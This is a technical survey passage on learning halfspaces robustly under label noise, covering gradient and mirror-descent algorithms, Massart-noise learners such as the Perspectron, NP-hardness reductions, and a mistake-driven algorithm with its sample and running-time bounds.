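An appendix to the same paper proves the γ/2 guarantee another way. It models the probability of a positive label as a function of the score that rises linearly from η at −γ to 1 − η at γ, and fits w to this model with a convex loss. If w fails to classify an input correctly with margin γ/2, the predicted probability is off by at least (1 − 2η)/4, so when the squared error in the probabilities is small, there can be only a few such inputs.

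### Mirror descent in the dual norm

To minimize φ, the learner takes one fresh example at a time. The gradient is −(1 − λ)yx/γ if y⟨w, x⟩ ≤ γ and −λyx/γ otherwise. Under L_2 perturbations, the learner subtracts a small multiple of this gradient from w and, if w is then longer than 1, scales it back to length 1.

For other norms, Montasser and colleagues use stochastic mirror descent. It maps w to new coordinates with the gradient of a potential function ψ, takes the step there, maps the result back and projects it onto the set ‖w‖_q ≤ 1. The potential is ½‖w‖_q² when q > 1. For L_∞ perturbations, where q = 1, it is the entropy Σ wᵢ log wᵢ, and a step multiplies each weight by a factor instead of adding to it. (The entropy needs positive weights, so a learner can write each weight as the difference of two positive ones.)

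The change of geometry lowers the bound on the number of steps in high dimension. For ordinary gradient descent, the standard bound grows with the square of the gradient's L_2 length. An input in the unit L_∞ ball can have L_2 length √d, so this bound contains a factor of d. With the entropy potential, the factor is log d. For an image of 784 pixels, the factor is about 7 instead of 784.

Montasser and colleagues put the number of examples at order 1/(ε²γ²(1 − 2η)²) for L_2. This seems too low, because the slope of φ is as large as (1 − λ)/γ, and the count in their mirror descent lemma grows with the square of the slope. That raises the count to order 1/(ε²γ⁴(1 − 2η)²), which in the running example is roughly 98,000 instead of 3,900, up to a constant. Both counts are polynomial, so the conclusion that the problem is efficiently solvable still holds.

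### Efficient learners may need more examples

With clean labels, the Perceptron learns a halfspace with L_2 margin γ from about 1/(γ²ε) examples, which is optimal in high dimension. With random label noise at a fixed rate, the same number is enough, up to logarithmic factors, for a learner with unlimited computing time. In *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise*, Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2023) asked whether an efficient algorithm could also learn from that many examples.

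Their algorithm needs about 1/(γ²ε²). It runs gradient descent with slopes η and 1 − η, changing slope at the boundary instead of at distance γ from it. Call this gradient g(w). For a single input, the analysis rests on the identity

⟨g(w) − g(w*), w − w*⟩ = (1 − 2η)(|⟨w, x⟩| + |⟨w*, x⟩|) if w and w* disagree on x,

and zero if they agree. Since |⟨w*, x⟩| ≥ γ, each disagreement contributes at least (1 − 2η)γ. Standard bounds for gradient descent limit the sum of these products over all the steps, and so limit the disagreements. The result bounds ordinary error only.

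They also proved a lower bound for statistical query algorithms, which see approximate averages over the data instead of individual examples. In their construction, the inputs are random strings of about 1/γ signs, and noise flips a third of the labels. The hidden halfspace is positive on a fraction of inputs of order ε, so the data look almost the same as data with labels independent of the inputs. The hidden direction can be any of exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, and simulating a query accurate enough to detect one of them takes about 1/(γ^(1/2)ε²) examples. An algorithm with less accurate queries needs a number of them exponential in a power of 1/γ.

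Ignoring constants and logarithms, for γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 a learner with unlimited computation needs 10,000 examples and the efficient algorithm needs a million. The lower bound is about 32,000, which suggests that the gap is real but leaves its size uncertain. The bound also applies to robust learners, because robust error is never smaller than ordinary error. *Near-Optimal Bounds for Learning Gaussian Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* (2023) finds a similar gap for halfspaces with a threshold when the inputs are Gaussian.

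### Massart noise: fewer flipped labels, a worse classifier

Under Massart noise, where the probability of a flip at x is some η(x) ≤ η, the two-slope loss can fail.

Removing noise from some of the labels can increase the error of the minimizer of φ. Let 60% of the inputs be at (1, 0) and 40% at (−0.06, 0.08), all with true label +1, and let γ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1. The halfspace (0.28, 0.96) has scores 0.28 and 0.06, so it is robust at radius γ on both inputs. If noise flips 10% of the labels at each input, the minimizer of φ is about (0.39, 0.92), which predicts the true label at both and has an error of 0.1. If we remove the noise at the first input only, the minimizer moves to about (0.89, 0.46), whose score at the second input is −0.016. It is then wrong on the 90% of labels there that are +1, so its error rises from 0.1 to 0.4 · 0.9 = 0.36.

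The loss fails because λ balances rewards and penalties for only one noise rate. At an input with no noise, only the rewards remain, so the learner can gain more by raising a score that is already high than it loses by misclassifying inputs near the boundary.

Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, state more generally that for every decreasing convex loss there is a distribution with margin γ on which the minimizer misclassifies a fraction min(η/(8γ), 1/2) of the examples. At η = 0.1, this fraction reaches one half when γ falls to 0.025.

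The failure also occurs in practice. Chen, Koehler and colleagues varied the label noise across demographic groups in the UCI Adult census data in *Classification Under Misspecification* (2020). Adding noise outside a target group could make off-the-shelf algorithms much less accurate for people inside it.

### Algorithms for Massart noise with a margin

Efficient learning under Massart noise was an open problem from 1988 until 2019. According to *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020), nobody knew before 2019 whether an efficient algorithm could achieve 49% error when the noise rate was at most 1%.

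The 2019 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues still minimizes a convex loss, but trusts the result only far from the boundary. The loss is (1 − λ)|⟨w, x⟩| on an error and −λ|⟨w, x⟩| on a correct prediction, with λ = η + ε. Its average at an input x is

(err(w, x) − λ) · |⟨w, x⟩|,

where err(w, x) is the probability that w disagrees with the label of x. Under w* this is at most −γε everywhere, so the minimizer w also has a negative average loss. Now draw a threshold T at random between 0 and 1 and keep only the inputs with |⟨w, x⟩| ≥ T. An input survives with probability |⟨w, x⟩|, so the expected value of err(w, x) − λ over the kept inputs equals the average loss, which is negative. Therefore some threshold exists beyond which w has an error rate below λ.

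The algorithm uses w to label the inputs beyond that threshold, removes them and repeats the process on the rest. In the 60–40 example, the first round gives w as about (0.98, 0.21), which misclassifies the second input, but with a score of only −0.04. Any threshold between 0.05 and 0.9 selects only the first input. The second round runs on the second input alone and classifies it correctly. The final classifier is a list of halfspaces and thresholds, so the learner is improper.

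Chen and colleagues gave the first proper learner. They observed that w* has negative loss under every reweighting of the inputs, while a halfspace whose error is too large has positive loss under some reweighting. Their algorithm searches bands around the current boundary for such a reweighting and updates w to reduce the loss under it.

Two independent papers then reduced the number of examples to the level known for random noise. Dividing the loss above by |⟨w, x⟩| would leave exactly err(w, x) − λ, the quantity the learner wants to minimize, but the result is not convex in w. Diakonikolas and Zarifis (2025), in *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, instead divide by the value of |⟨w, x⟩| at the previous iterate, which is fixed during the step, or by γ/2 if that is larger.

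Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin*, use the same idea in an algorithm they call the Perspectron. Its entire update, with step size a and β = 1 − 2η, is

w ← w − a(β · sign⟨w, x⟩ − y) · x/(|⟨w, x⟩| + γ).

The paper proves that whenever w has error at least η + ε, the average step has a component of at least 2εa towards w*. Each update has length at most 2a/γ, which adds at most 4a²/γ² to the squared distance from w*. Since the squared distance starts at 1 and cannot become negative, for a suitable a the iterates cannot all have error that high for more than about 16/(ε²γ²) steps. The best iterate is then chosen using a fresh sample.

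In the 60–40 example, dividing by the score corrects the imbalance. At w = (0.89, 0.46), where minimizing the two-slope loss gets stuck, the average Perspectron step is a · (−0.45, 0.77), which turns w towards the second input.

The table below compares the guarantees for L_2 margins, omitting constants, logarithms and factors of 1 − 2η. Here n is the number of examples.

| Result | Noise | Output | Examples | Running time | What is at most η + ε |
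|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montasser and colleagues | random | halfspace | 1/(γ⁴ε²) | polynomial | robust error at (1 − c)γ |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2023 | random | halfspace | 1/(γ²ε²) | nd/(γ²ε²) | ordinary error |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2019 | Massart | list of halfspaces | 1/(γ³ε⁵) | polynomial | ordinary error |
| Chen and colleagues | Massart | halfspace | 1/(γ⁴ε³) | polynomial | ordinary error |
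| Diakonikolas and Zarifis | Massart | halfspace | 1/(γ²ε²) | nd/ε | ordinary error |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | Massart | halfspace | 1/(γ²ε²) | d/(γ²ε⁴) | ordinary error |

Under Massart noise, η can be well above the error of the best halfspace, which is the average of η(x). In the 60–40 example, that average is 0.04, while the theorems guarantee only 0.1 + ε. Chen and colleagues proved that statistical query algorithms need more than polynomially many queries to get arbitrarily close to the best halfspace's error. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for all efficient algorithms, under a widely believed cryptographic assumption. Diakonikolas and Zarifis regard this line of work as strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can do better than η in general.

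### From ordinary error to robust error under Massart noise

The four Massart results assume that w* has a margin but do not show that the learned classifier has one, so none of them guarantees robustness. If the classifier is a list of halfspaces, an adversary can also push an input across one of the thresholds, so that a different halfspace labels it. In 2020, Montasser and colleagues left Massart noise to future work.

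The Perspectron's average update is zero at any input that w classifies correctly and whose noise rate is exactly η, however close the input is to the boundary. So the algorithm does not tend to widen a margin that is too small.

A small change to the update appears to fix this for L_2 perturbations. This result is derived here, not taken from a published theorem, but the proof is short. If |⟨w, x⟩| > γ/2, the new update adds a · k · yx/|⟨w, x⟩| to w, where k is η if w predicts the label y and 1 − η if it does not. If |⟨w, x⟩| ≤ γ/2, the update treats the example as an error whatever w predicts, and adds a(1 − η) · yx · 2/(γ(1 − 2η)) to w. After each step, the algorithm scales w back to length 1 if it is longer.

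Let z and z* be the scores of w and w* at x, each multiplied by the true label, so that z* ≥ γ. The progress at x is the inner product of the average step with w* − w, divided by a.

- If z > γ/2, the robust error at radius γ/2 is η(x). The progress is (η − η(x))(z* − z)/z, which is at least η(x) − η.
- If z is between −γ/2 and γ/2, the robust error is 1. Since z* − z is at least γ/2, the progress is at least 1 − η.
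- If z < −γ/2, the robust error is 1 − η(x). The progress is (1 − η − η(x))(z* − z)/|z|, which is at least 1 − η(x) − η.

In every case, the progress is at least the robust error minus η. As long as w's robust error is at least η + ε, the average step therefore has a component of at least εa towards w*, and the distance argument for the Perspectron applies again. The steps are longer by a factor of up to 1/(1 − 2η), so the learner needs about 1/(γ²(1 − 2η)²ε²) examples to reach robust error η + ε at radius γ/2. The argument also works at radius (1 − c)γ, with the number of examples again growing like 1/c².

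## Why arbitrary label errors make the problem NP-hard

Robust ERM is NP-hard in the agnostic setting, where labels can be wrong in any pattern. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, including thousands for which nobody has found a fast method.

The problem is already NP-hard at γ = 0, where the adversary cannot move any points. The task is then to find a halfspace that disagrees with the fewest labels, a classical problem called minimizing disagreements.

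### Minimizing disagreements

If the wrong labels were known, the learner could delete those points and use linear programming to find a halfspace that fits the rest. But with 1,000 points and 10 unknown wrong labels, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of 10 points to try.

Daniely (2015), in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, notes that this problem is essentially equivalent to proper agnostic learning. A proper learner can solve it when given examples drawn at random from the list of m points and an ε below 1/m. The learner's halfspace then makes less than one more error on the list than the best halfspace does, so the two make the same number of errors. Conversely, by the VC bound, a halfspace with the fewest errors on a large enough random sample is nearly the best on the whole distribution.

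Johnson and Preparata proved in 1978 that finding the best halfspace is NP-hard, according to Bhattacharyya, Ghoshal and Saket (2017), *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds*. Later papers asked how close to the best an efficient algorithm could get. Before 2006, the strongest result showed that no efficient algorithm could always come within a factor of 85/84 of the largest possible number of correct labels. If the best halfspace was right on 99% of the points, this result did not rule out an efficient algorithm that found one that was right on 97.8%.

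In *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces*, Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues (2006) showed that for every ε > 0, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that classifies a fraction 1/2 + ε of the points correctly, even if some halfspace classifies a fraction 1 − ε correctly. Getting half of them right is trivial, because for any halfspace, either it or its opposite does so. Feldman and colleagues credit Guruswami and Raghavendra with an independent proof that works even when every coordinate is 0 or 1.

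The 2006 proof starts from vertex cover, the problem of choosing as few vertices of a graph as possible so that every edge has a chosen endpoint. Each vertex i has a variable xᵢ, equal to 1 if the vertex is chosen and 0 if not. The proof writes down the equation xᵢ = 0 for each vertex and three equations for each edge:

xᵢ + xⱼ = 1, xᵢ = 1, xⱼ = 1.

Exactly two of an edge's three equations hold whether one or both of its endpoints are chosen. A smaller cover therefore satisfies more equations in total, because more of the equations xᵢ = 0 hold.

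The difference is small at first, so the proof amplifies it by multiplying equations in pairs and combining several equations into many weighted sums. It is then hard to distinguish systems in which nearly all equations can hold at once from systems in which nearly none can. Each equation becomes two labeled points. A halfspace classifies one correctly when the left side is not much smaller than the right side, and the other when it is not much larger. A halfspace that solves the equation gets both points right, while one that misses by more than the tolerance gets exactly one right. A halfspace that solves almost no equations is therefore right on about half the points.

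Two later papers extended this result to easier versions of the problem. In *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*, Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) proved that the problem stays hard even when a monomial, the AND of some yes-or-no features, explains almost all the labels. Bhattacharyya and colleagues proved that it is still NP-hard to beat random guessing when the learner can return the sign of a polynomial of any constant degree instead of a halfspace.

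### A reduction from Label Cover

Most hardness proofs for agnostic halfspaces start from a problem called Label Cover. The input is a graph in which every edge joins one of k left vertices to a right vertex. The solver gives each left vertex a label from a fixed list, and each edge has a rule that translates its left vertex's label into a label for its right vertex. A labeling covers a right vertex if the labels of all its neighbours translate to the same right label. The goal is to cover as many right vertices as possible.

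In their 2020 paper on robust halfspaces, Diakonikolas and colleagues give a simplified version of a reduction that Arora, Babai, Stern and Sweedyk published in 1997. The halfspace has one weight w(u, σ) for each pair of a left vertex u and a label σ. A labeling corresponds to the halfspace with weight 1/k on each chosen pair and 0 on every other pair. The reduction uses three kinds of constraints:

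- **Zero constraints:** w(u, σ) ≤ 0 for every pair.
- **Sum constraints:** the weights of each left vertex add up to at least 1/k.
- **Matching constraints:** if u and u′ are neighbours of the same right vertex, then for every right label, the labels of u that translate to it have the same total weight as the labels of u′ that translate to it.

A labeling that covers every right vertex satisfies all the sum and matching constraints. It violates only k of the zero constraints, one for each chosen pair.

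Each constraint then becomes a training example x with label +1, which the halfspace w classifies correctly when ⟨w, x⟩ > 0. To put the constraints in this form, the reduction replaces the constant 1 with an extra weight w₀, which one more example requires to be positive. It also adds a small slack s to make each inequality strict, so that w(u, σ) ≤ 0 becomes s·w₀ − w(u, σ) > 0. The reduction repeats every example, except those for the zero constraints, enough times that misclassifying one and its copies adds more errors than violating all the zero constraints.

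For example, let the left vertices be a and b, with labels 1 and 2, so k = 2. Suppose there is one right vertex, which a labeling covers only if a and b have the same label. The matching constraints are

w(a,1) = w(b,1) and w(a,2) = w(b,2).

Giving both vertices label 1 corresponds to the weights (½, 0, ½, 0), in the order a1, a2, b1, b2. This halfspace violates only the zero constraints w(a,1) ≤ 0 and w(b,1) ≤ 0.

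Now add a second right vertex, which a labeling covers only if a and b have different labels. No labeling covers both right vertices. The new matching constraints are

w(a,1) = w(b,2) and w(a,2) = w(b,1),

which make all four weights equal. Since the two weights of each vertex must add up to at least ½, every weight is at least ¼. A halfspace can therefore satisfy the sum and matching constraints by splitting its weight between the two labels, but it then violates four zero constraints instead of two. The counts are the same for the strict inequalities with a slack of s = 0.1.

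The argument works for every Label Cover instance. We ignore the slack for simplicity. If w satisfies all the sum and matching constraints, each left vertex has at least one positive weight, so w violates at least k zero constraints. If it violates exactly k, each left vertex u has exactly one positive weight, whose label we take as φ(u).

To see that φ covers every right vertex, we take two neighbours u and u′ of the same right vertex and group the labels of u by the right label they translate to. The total weight of u is positive, so at least one group has positive weight, and that group must contain φ(u). The matching constraint gives the corresponding group for u′ the same positive weight, so it contains φ(u′). Therefore φ(u) and φ(u′) translate to the same right label. So the minimum number of errors is k if some labeling covers every right vertex, and more than k otherwise.

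Approximate solutions are also hard to find. Assume that every right vertex has two neighbours and every left vertex has the same number of edges. Suppose a halfspace makes at most αk errors, so that it has at most α positive weights per left vertex on average. At most a quarter of the left vertices have more than 4α positive weights, and these touch at most half of the right vertices. If we choose one positive label at random for each left vertex, the labeling covers each remaining right vertex with probability at least 1/(4α)², so on average it covers at least a fraction 1/(32α²) of all right vertices.

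Label Cover is NP-hard even if the solver only has to distinguish instances where some labeling covers everything from those where every labeling covers less than this fraction. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a halfspace whose number of errors is within any constant factor of the minimum.

In this construction, the k violated examples are the ones with wrong labels. With them removed, linear programming can find a halfspace that fits all the others. But choosing which k examples to remove amounts to choosing a label for every left vertex, which is the original puzzle.

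### Learners that may return any classifier

Every example in the reduction has the label +1, so a classifier that always outputs +1 makes no errors, and no perturbation changes its output. Adding the mirror image −x with label −1 for every x rules out this classifier without changing the conditions on w. But an improper learner can still store all the examples in a lookup table and make no errors on them. The reduction proves hardness only for learners that must return a halfspace, because the proof recovers a labeling from the halfspace's weights.

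A proof that rules out efficient improper learners needs data that are too varied to memorize and whose labels no efficient algorithm can predict. NP-hardness concerns a problem's worst instances, and nobody knows how to use it to generate random data with unpredictable labels. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed that proving learning is hard for every type of output hypothesis, under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, would require a major advance in complexity theory. The known hardness results for improper learners therefore rely on stronger assumptions.

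Daniely assumes that random K-XOR formulas are hard to recognize. A K-XOR formula is a list of constraints, each requiring either an odd or an even number of K yes-or-no variables to be true. In a random formula with many constraints, the best assignment satisfies about half of them. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, Gaussian elimination finds it quickly. But if the best assignment satisfies only 99%, the known algorithms need on the order of n^(K/2) constraints to distinguish the formula from a random one, where n is the number of variables.

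The proof turns formulas into labeled samples. An almost satisfiable formula gives a sample that some halfspace fits with few errors, while a random formula gives labels that are independent coin flips. We can distinguish the two by training the learner on part of the sample and testing its classifier on the rest. With coin-flip labels, every classifier has an error of about 1/2 on new examples, so a noticeably lower error shows that the formula is not random. The argument applies to any type of classifier the learner outputs.

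Daniely concludes that no efficient learner can guarantee an error of 1/2 − 1/n^c for any constant c, even if the best halfspace has an error below a fixed positive constant, such as 1%. The result also holds with a margin. The inputs are strings of n signs, which lie in the unit L_∞ ball, and some halfspace with an L_1 norm polynomial in n gives all but a small fraction of them a score above 1 on the correct side. Rescaled to L_1 norm 1, this halfspace has small robust error against L_∞ perturbations of radius one over a polynomial in n. Even when such a halfspace exists, no efficient learner can find a classifier whose ordinary error is noticeably below 1/2. The theorem leaves open whether improper learners can succeed at a constant radius.

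Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, reaches the same conclusion without margins, using an assumption that cryptographers rely on. A lattice is the grid of points formed by all whole-number combinations of some vectors. The assumption is that estimating the length of a lattice's shortest nonzero vector, even to within a polynomial factor, is hard in the worst case.

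Tiegel's inputs look like samples from a Gaussian distribution, but along one hidden direction they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, with labels that alternate from layer to layer. Distinguishing these inputs from Gaussian ones would solve the lattice problem. A polynomial of the position along the hidden direction can change sign between layers, and one of moderate degree labels every layer correctly except the outer ones, which contain few inputs. Treating every product of coordinates as a feature turns this polynomial into a halfspace in M dimensions. The best halfspace's error shrinks to zero as M grows, but more slowly than one over any polynomial in M. If the error were as small as (log M)/M, an efficient algorithm would exist.

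Racca, Sanyal and Singhal (2026), in *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning*, cite this hardness as a reason to assume structured inputs, such as Gaussian ones. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2023) prove in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression* that even for Gaussian inputs, getting within ε of the best halfspace's error takes time that grows rapidly as ε shrinks.

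### From radius zero to a positive radius

In an appendix to the 2020 paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues carry the NP-hardness of minimizing disagreements over to L_∞ perturbations of radius 0.5. Take a hard list of m points in the unit L_∞ ball. The new list contains:

- for each example (x, y), the point (x, y) with label y, so that the label also appears as an extra coordinate;
- more than αm copies of the point (1, …, 1, 0) with label +1, where α is the approximation factor to rule out.

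Suppose a halfspace v classifies most of the original points correctly, and scale it so that its L_1 norm is 1. In the Label Cover construction, the weights of the intended halfspace are never negative, so they add up to 1. Let the new halfspace be w = (v/2, 1/2), which also has L_1 norm 1. Since y² = 1, the margin of a new point is

y⟨w, (x, y)⟩ = ½ · y⟨v, x⟩ + ½.

This exceeds 0.5 if and only if v classifies x correctly. The copies of (1, …, 1, 0) score exactly 0.5, which the paper counts as correct for positive examples. So the robust errors of w at radius 0.5 are the ordinary errors of v.

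For example, let v = (0.5, 0.5) and x = (0.4, −0.2), so v predicts +1. The new weights are (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). If y = +1, the new point is (0.4, −0.2, 1) and its margin is 0.55. If y = −1, the new point is (0.4, −0.2, −1) and its margin is 0.45, so it counts as a robust error.

No other halfspace can do much better. If the weight on the label coordinate is more than 0.5, the other weights have an L_1 norm of less than 0.5, so the halfspace makes a robust error on every copy of (1, …, 1, 0), which is more than αm errors. If the weight is at most 0.5, a margin above 0.5 requires the other weights to classify x correctly by themselves, so there are at least as many errors as in the original problem.

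Therefore, for any constant α, no polynomial-time proper learner can guarantee a robust error of at most α·OPT_γ + ε at the exact radius γ, unless randomized algorithms can solve NP-hard problems efficiently. The same construction works for every radius up to 0.5.

The hardness comes from the arbitrary label errors, not from the adversary. The label coordinate exactly cancels the effect of the attack, leaving the problem of minimizing disagreements. If some halfspace had no robust errors on the new list of examples, the linear program for L_∞ perturbations would find one.

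These instances are hard only if the learner must be robust at exactly radius 0.5. Suppose the original points have 1,000 coordinates, with at most ten nonzero in each point, as is typical of the Label Cover construction. A halfspace can give each of the 1,000 coordinates a weight of 0.0005 and the label coordinate a weight of 0.5. The original coordinates then change the score by at most 0.005, so every example has a margin of at least 0.495, and the copies of (1, …, 1, 0) have a margin of 0.5. This halfspace therefore makes no robust errors at radius 0.49, even though its weights can be chosen without solving the original hard problem.

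A smaller radius is not enough if the learner must still match the best error exactly. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2019), in *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin*, prove this for L_2 margins by a reduction from the clique problem, which asks whether a graph contains k vertices that are all connected to each other. Each vertex i has a weight wᵢ. The intended halfspace gives the clique's vertices a weight of 1/√k and all others a weight of 0. For every pair of vertices without an edge, a constraint with many copies requires

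wᵢ + wⱼ ≤ 1/√k,

so a halfspace can't give both vertices the full weight of 1/√k. A constraint with few copies requires wᵢ ≥ 1/√k for each vertex. A halfspace violates this constraint at every vertex it leaves out, so the halfspace with the fewest errors selects the largest clique. With some slack in the constraints, the intended halfspace satisfies the others with a margin of order 1/√k.

The learner in this theorem only needs an ordinary error of at most OPT_γ + ε, so its halfspace need not be robust. Even so, its running time cannot be a polynomial in d and 1/ε multiplied by some function of 1/γ. Such an algorithm would find cliques of size k in time f(k) times a fixed power of the number of vertices, which most complexity theorists believe is impossible. Ben-David and Simon gave a proper learner in 2000 that matches the best error, but its running time contains a factor of 1/ε raised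 to a power of about 1/γ². At γ = 0.1, that power is about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

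## Allowing a slightly smaller radius and slightly more error: the mistake-driven algorithm

The last two hardness results each depend on an exact requirement: robustness at the full radius in one case, and an error that matches the best halfspace's in the other. In 2020, Diakonikolas and colleagues relaxed both requirements. Their learner has to return a halfspace whose robust risk at radius (1 − ν)γ is at most

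(1 + δ) · OPT_γ + ε.

The radius slack ν is the fraction of the radius that the learner may give up. The approximation factor α = 1 + δ allows the learner extra error of up to δ times the best halfspace's error. From here on, δ has this meaning and is not a failure probability. Suppose ν, δ and the radius γ are all 0.1, and the best halfspace has a robust risk of 5% at that radius. The learner then needs a robust risk of at most 5.5% + ε at radius 0.09.

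Even a small reduction in radius can weaken the guarantee substantially, because the benchmark OPT_γ is measured at the full radius. If many examples have margins between 0.09 and 0.1, OPT_γ can be far above the best robust risk at 0.09. The guarantee is strong only when some halfspace has low robust risk at the larger radius.

### An online learner that makes few mistakes

The algorithm is built around an online learner, which receives examples one at a time and keeps a current weight vector w. The learner makes a mistake whenever the next example has a margin of at most (1 − ν)γ under w. If some w* gives every example in the sequence a margin of more than γ, the learner makes at most M mistakes, regardless of the sequence's length or order.

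For L_2 perturbations, a simple update achieves this. Start with w = 0. After a mistake on (x, y), add νγ · yx to w, and if w is now longer than 1, scale it back to length 1. Before the scaling, the squared distance to w* becomes

‖w − w*‖² − 2νγ · y⟨w* − w, x⟩ + ν²γ²‖x‖².

Since y⟨w*, x⟩ is more than γ and y⟨w, x⟩ is at most (1 − ν)γ, the inner product in the middle is at least νγ. The input x has length at most 1, so each mistake lowers the squared distance by at least ν²γ². Scaling w back cannot move it away from w*, which lies in the unit ball. Since the squared distance starts at 1 or less, the argument used for the Perspectron gives

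M ≤ 1/(ν²γ²).

For ν = γ = 0.1, the bound is 10,000 mistakes. As ν approaches zero, each mistake brings w closer to w* by a smaller amount and the bound goes to infinity, which is why the slack matters.

Diakonikolas and colleagues take their mistake bound from Gentile (2001), in *A New Approximate Maximal Margin Classification Algorithm*. Gentile's learner does not need to know γ. Its step size and the margin it demands both shrink like 1/√k, where k counts the corrections so far. For L_p perturbations with finite p ≥ 2, it makes at most

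2(p − 1)/γ² · (2/ν − 1)² + 8/ν − 4

mistakes, which is of order (p − 1)/(ν²γ²). In the example with p = 2, this comes to about 72,000, and Gentile notes that the constants are not optimized.

For L_∞ perturbations, Gentile sets p = 2 ln d. The L_p norm of an input is then at most √e ≈ 1.65 times its L_∞ norm, and the bound becomes O(log d/(ν²γ²)). However, this learner limits the L_q norm of w, while robustness to L_∞ perturbations depends on the L_1 norm, which can be up to √e times the L_q norm. The multiplicative update from the section on label noise avoids this mismatch by keeping the L_1 norm at 1 or less. The same distance argument, with relative entropy in place of squared length, then gives M ≤ 2 ln(2d)/(ν²γ²), which is about 147,000 for images of 784 pixels and ν = γ = 0.1.

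### Guessing which examples to trust

With arbitrary label errors, no w* has a margin above γ on the whole training set, so the mistake bound does not apply to that set. Let w* be the halfspace with the fewest γ-margin errors on the m training examples. The examples where it makes these errors are bad, and the rest are good. If the online learner received only good examples, it would make at most M mistakes. The algorithm has no access to w*, so it guesses which examples are good.

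One run starts with an empty list and repeats these steps up to M + 1 times:

1. Run the online learner on the list to get a halfspace w.
2. Find the set T of all training examples with margin at most (1 − ν)γ under w.
3. If T is empty, return w. Otherwise flip a fair coin and return w on heads.
4. On tails, draw a random example from T and add it to the end of the list.

If no step returns a halfspace, the run returns the last w. The full algorithm performs many independent runs and keeps the halfspace with the fewest training examples in T.

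Let b be the number of bad examples. A run succeeds if it returns a w for which T contains at most (1 + δ)b examples. Consider a round in which the list so far contains only good examples.

If T has more than (1 + δ)b examples, the run should continue, which happens with probability 1/2. At most b members of T are bad, so the random draw is good with probability at least

1 − b/|T| ≥ δ/(1 + δ) ≥ δ/2.

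The round therefore goes well with probability at least δ/4. If T has at most (1 + δ)b examples, w is already good enough, and the run returns it with probability at least 1/2.

So each round goes well with probability at least δ/4, and all of them do with probability at least (δ/4)^(M+1). When they all go well, the run returns a good halfspace. If it did not, it would have drawn M + 1 good examples, each of which the online learner got wrong when it was drawn. Since w* has a margin above γ on all of them, this would contradict the mistake bound.

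M therefore limits how many lucky guesses a run needs, and the approximation factor makes each guess reasonably likely to succeed. For example, if 50 of 1,000 training examples are bad and w fails on 300, at least 250 of those failures are good examples, so a random draw from them is good at least 83% of the time. When w fails on 56, as few as 6 may be good. With δ = 0.1, the run may stop at 55 failures, so it never has to draw the only good example among 51.

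In a small example, the data are four copies of (1, 0) and four of (0, 1), all labeled +, and two copies of (0.6, 0.8) labeled −. Any halfspace that labels (1, 0) and (0, 1) positive also labels (0.6, 0.8) positive, so the minimum number of errors is two. With γ = 0.5 and ν = 0.6, the learner needs margins above 0.2 and takes steps of size 0.3. We ignore the coin for now.

At w = 0, all ten examples are in T, and the first draw is a good example with probability 8/10. If it is (1, 0), w becomes (0.3, 0). T now holds the four copies of (0, 1) and the two bad examples, so the next draw is good with probability 4/6. A good draw moves w to (0.3, 0.3), which gives all eight good examples a score of 0.3. Starting with (0, 1) works the same way. A run thus reaches the optimum in two draws with probability 53%. The general bound, with M = 11 and δ = 0.1, guarantees a probability of only about 6 ×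 10⁻²⁰.

Instead of flipping the coin, a run can always continue and keep the best w it has found, since it computes T in every round anyway. By the same argument, it succeeds with probability at least (δ/(1 + δ))^M. For δ = 0.1, the guaranteed chance per round rises from 1/40 to 1/11.

### The running time

If one run succeeds with probability s, then 2.4/s independent runs include a success with probability above 90%. The number of runs is therefore of order (4/δ)^(M+1), and each run takes polynomial time. For finite p, substituting the bound on M gives a total of

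(1/δ)^O(p/(ν²γ²)) · poly(d/ε).

For L_∞, M contains a factor of log d. Since a^(log d) = d^(log a), this factor turns the number of runs into a power of d, and the total is

d^O(log(1/δ)/(ν²γ²)) · poly(1/ε).

With ν, δ and γ fixed, both running times are polynomial in d. As γ shrinks, the exponent of d stays the same under L_2 but grows like 1/γ² under L_∞. Lower bounds show that proper learners cannot do much better in either case, at least when ν is small.

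The halfspace must also be robust on new data. Diakonikolas and colleagues run the algorithm with slack ν/2 and use the other half to generalize from the sample to the distribution. Standard margin bounds then require about p/(ε²ν²γ²) examples for finite p and log d/(ε²ν²γ²) for L_∞. For finite p the number of examples does not depend on d, but halving the slack makes M four times as large. In moderate dimension the VC bound is better, since it compares the robust risks on the sample and the distribution at the same radius and needs no slack. Ignoring constants, with ν = γ = ε = 0.1 and p = 2, the margin bound requires about two million examples and the VC bound about 100d, which is fewer up to d = 20,000.

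The algorithm is still impractical. For ν = γ = δ = 0.1 and p = 2, M is 10,000 and the guarantee requires more than 40^10,000 runs, or about 10^16,000. Dropping the coin reduces this to about 10^10,400. For d = 100 and m = 10,000, there are at most about 10^245 error patterns, so trying each one would be much faster. If m = 100d, the number of patterns does not exceed 10^16,000 until d is about 6,600. The theorem does show that, for a fixed L_2 margin, the exponential part of the running time does not depend on the dimension.

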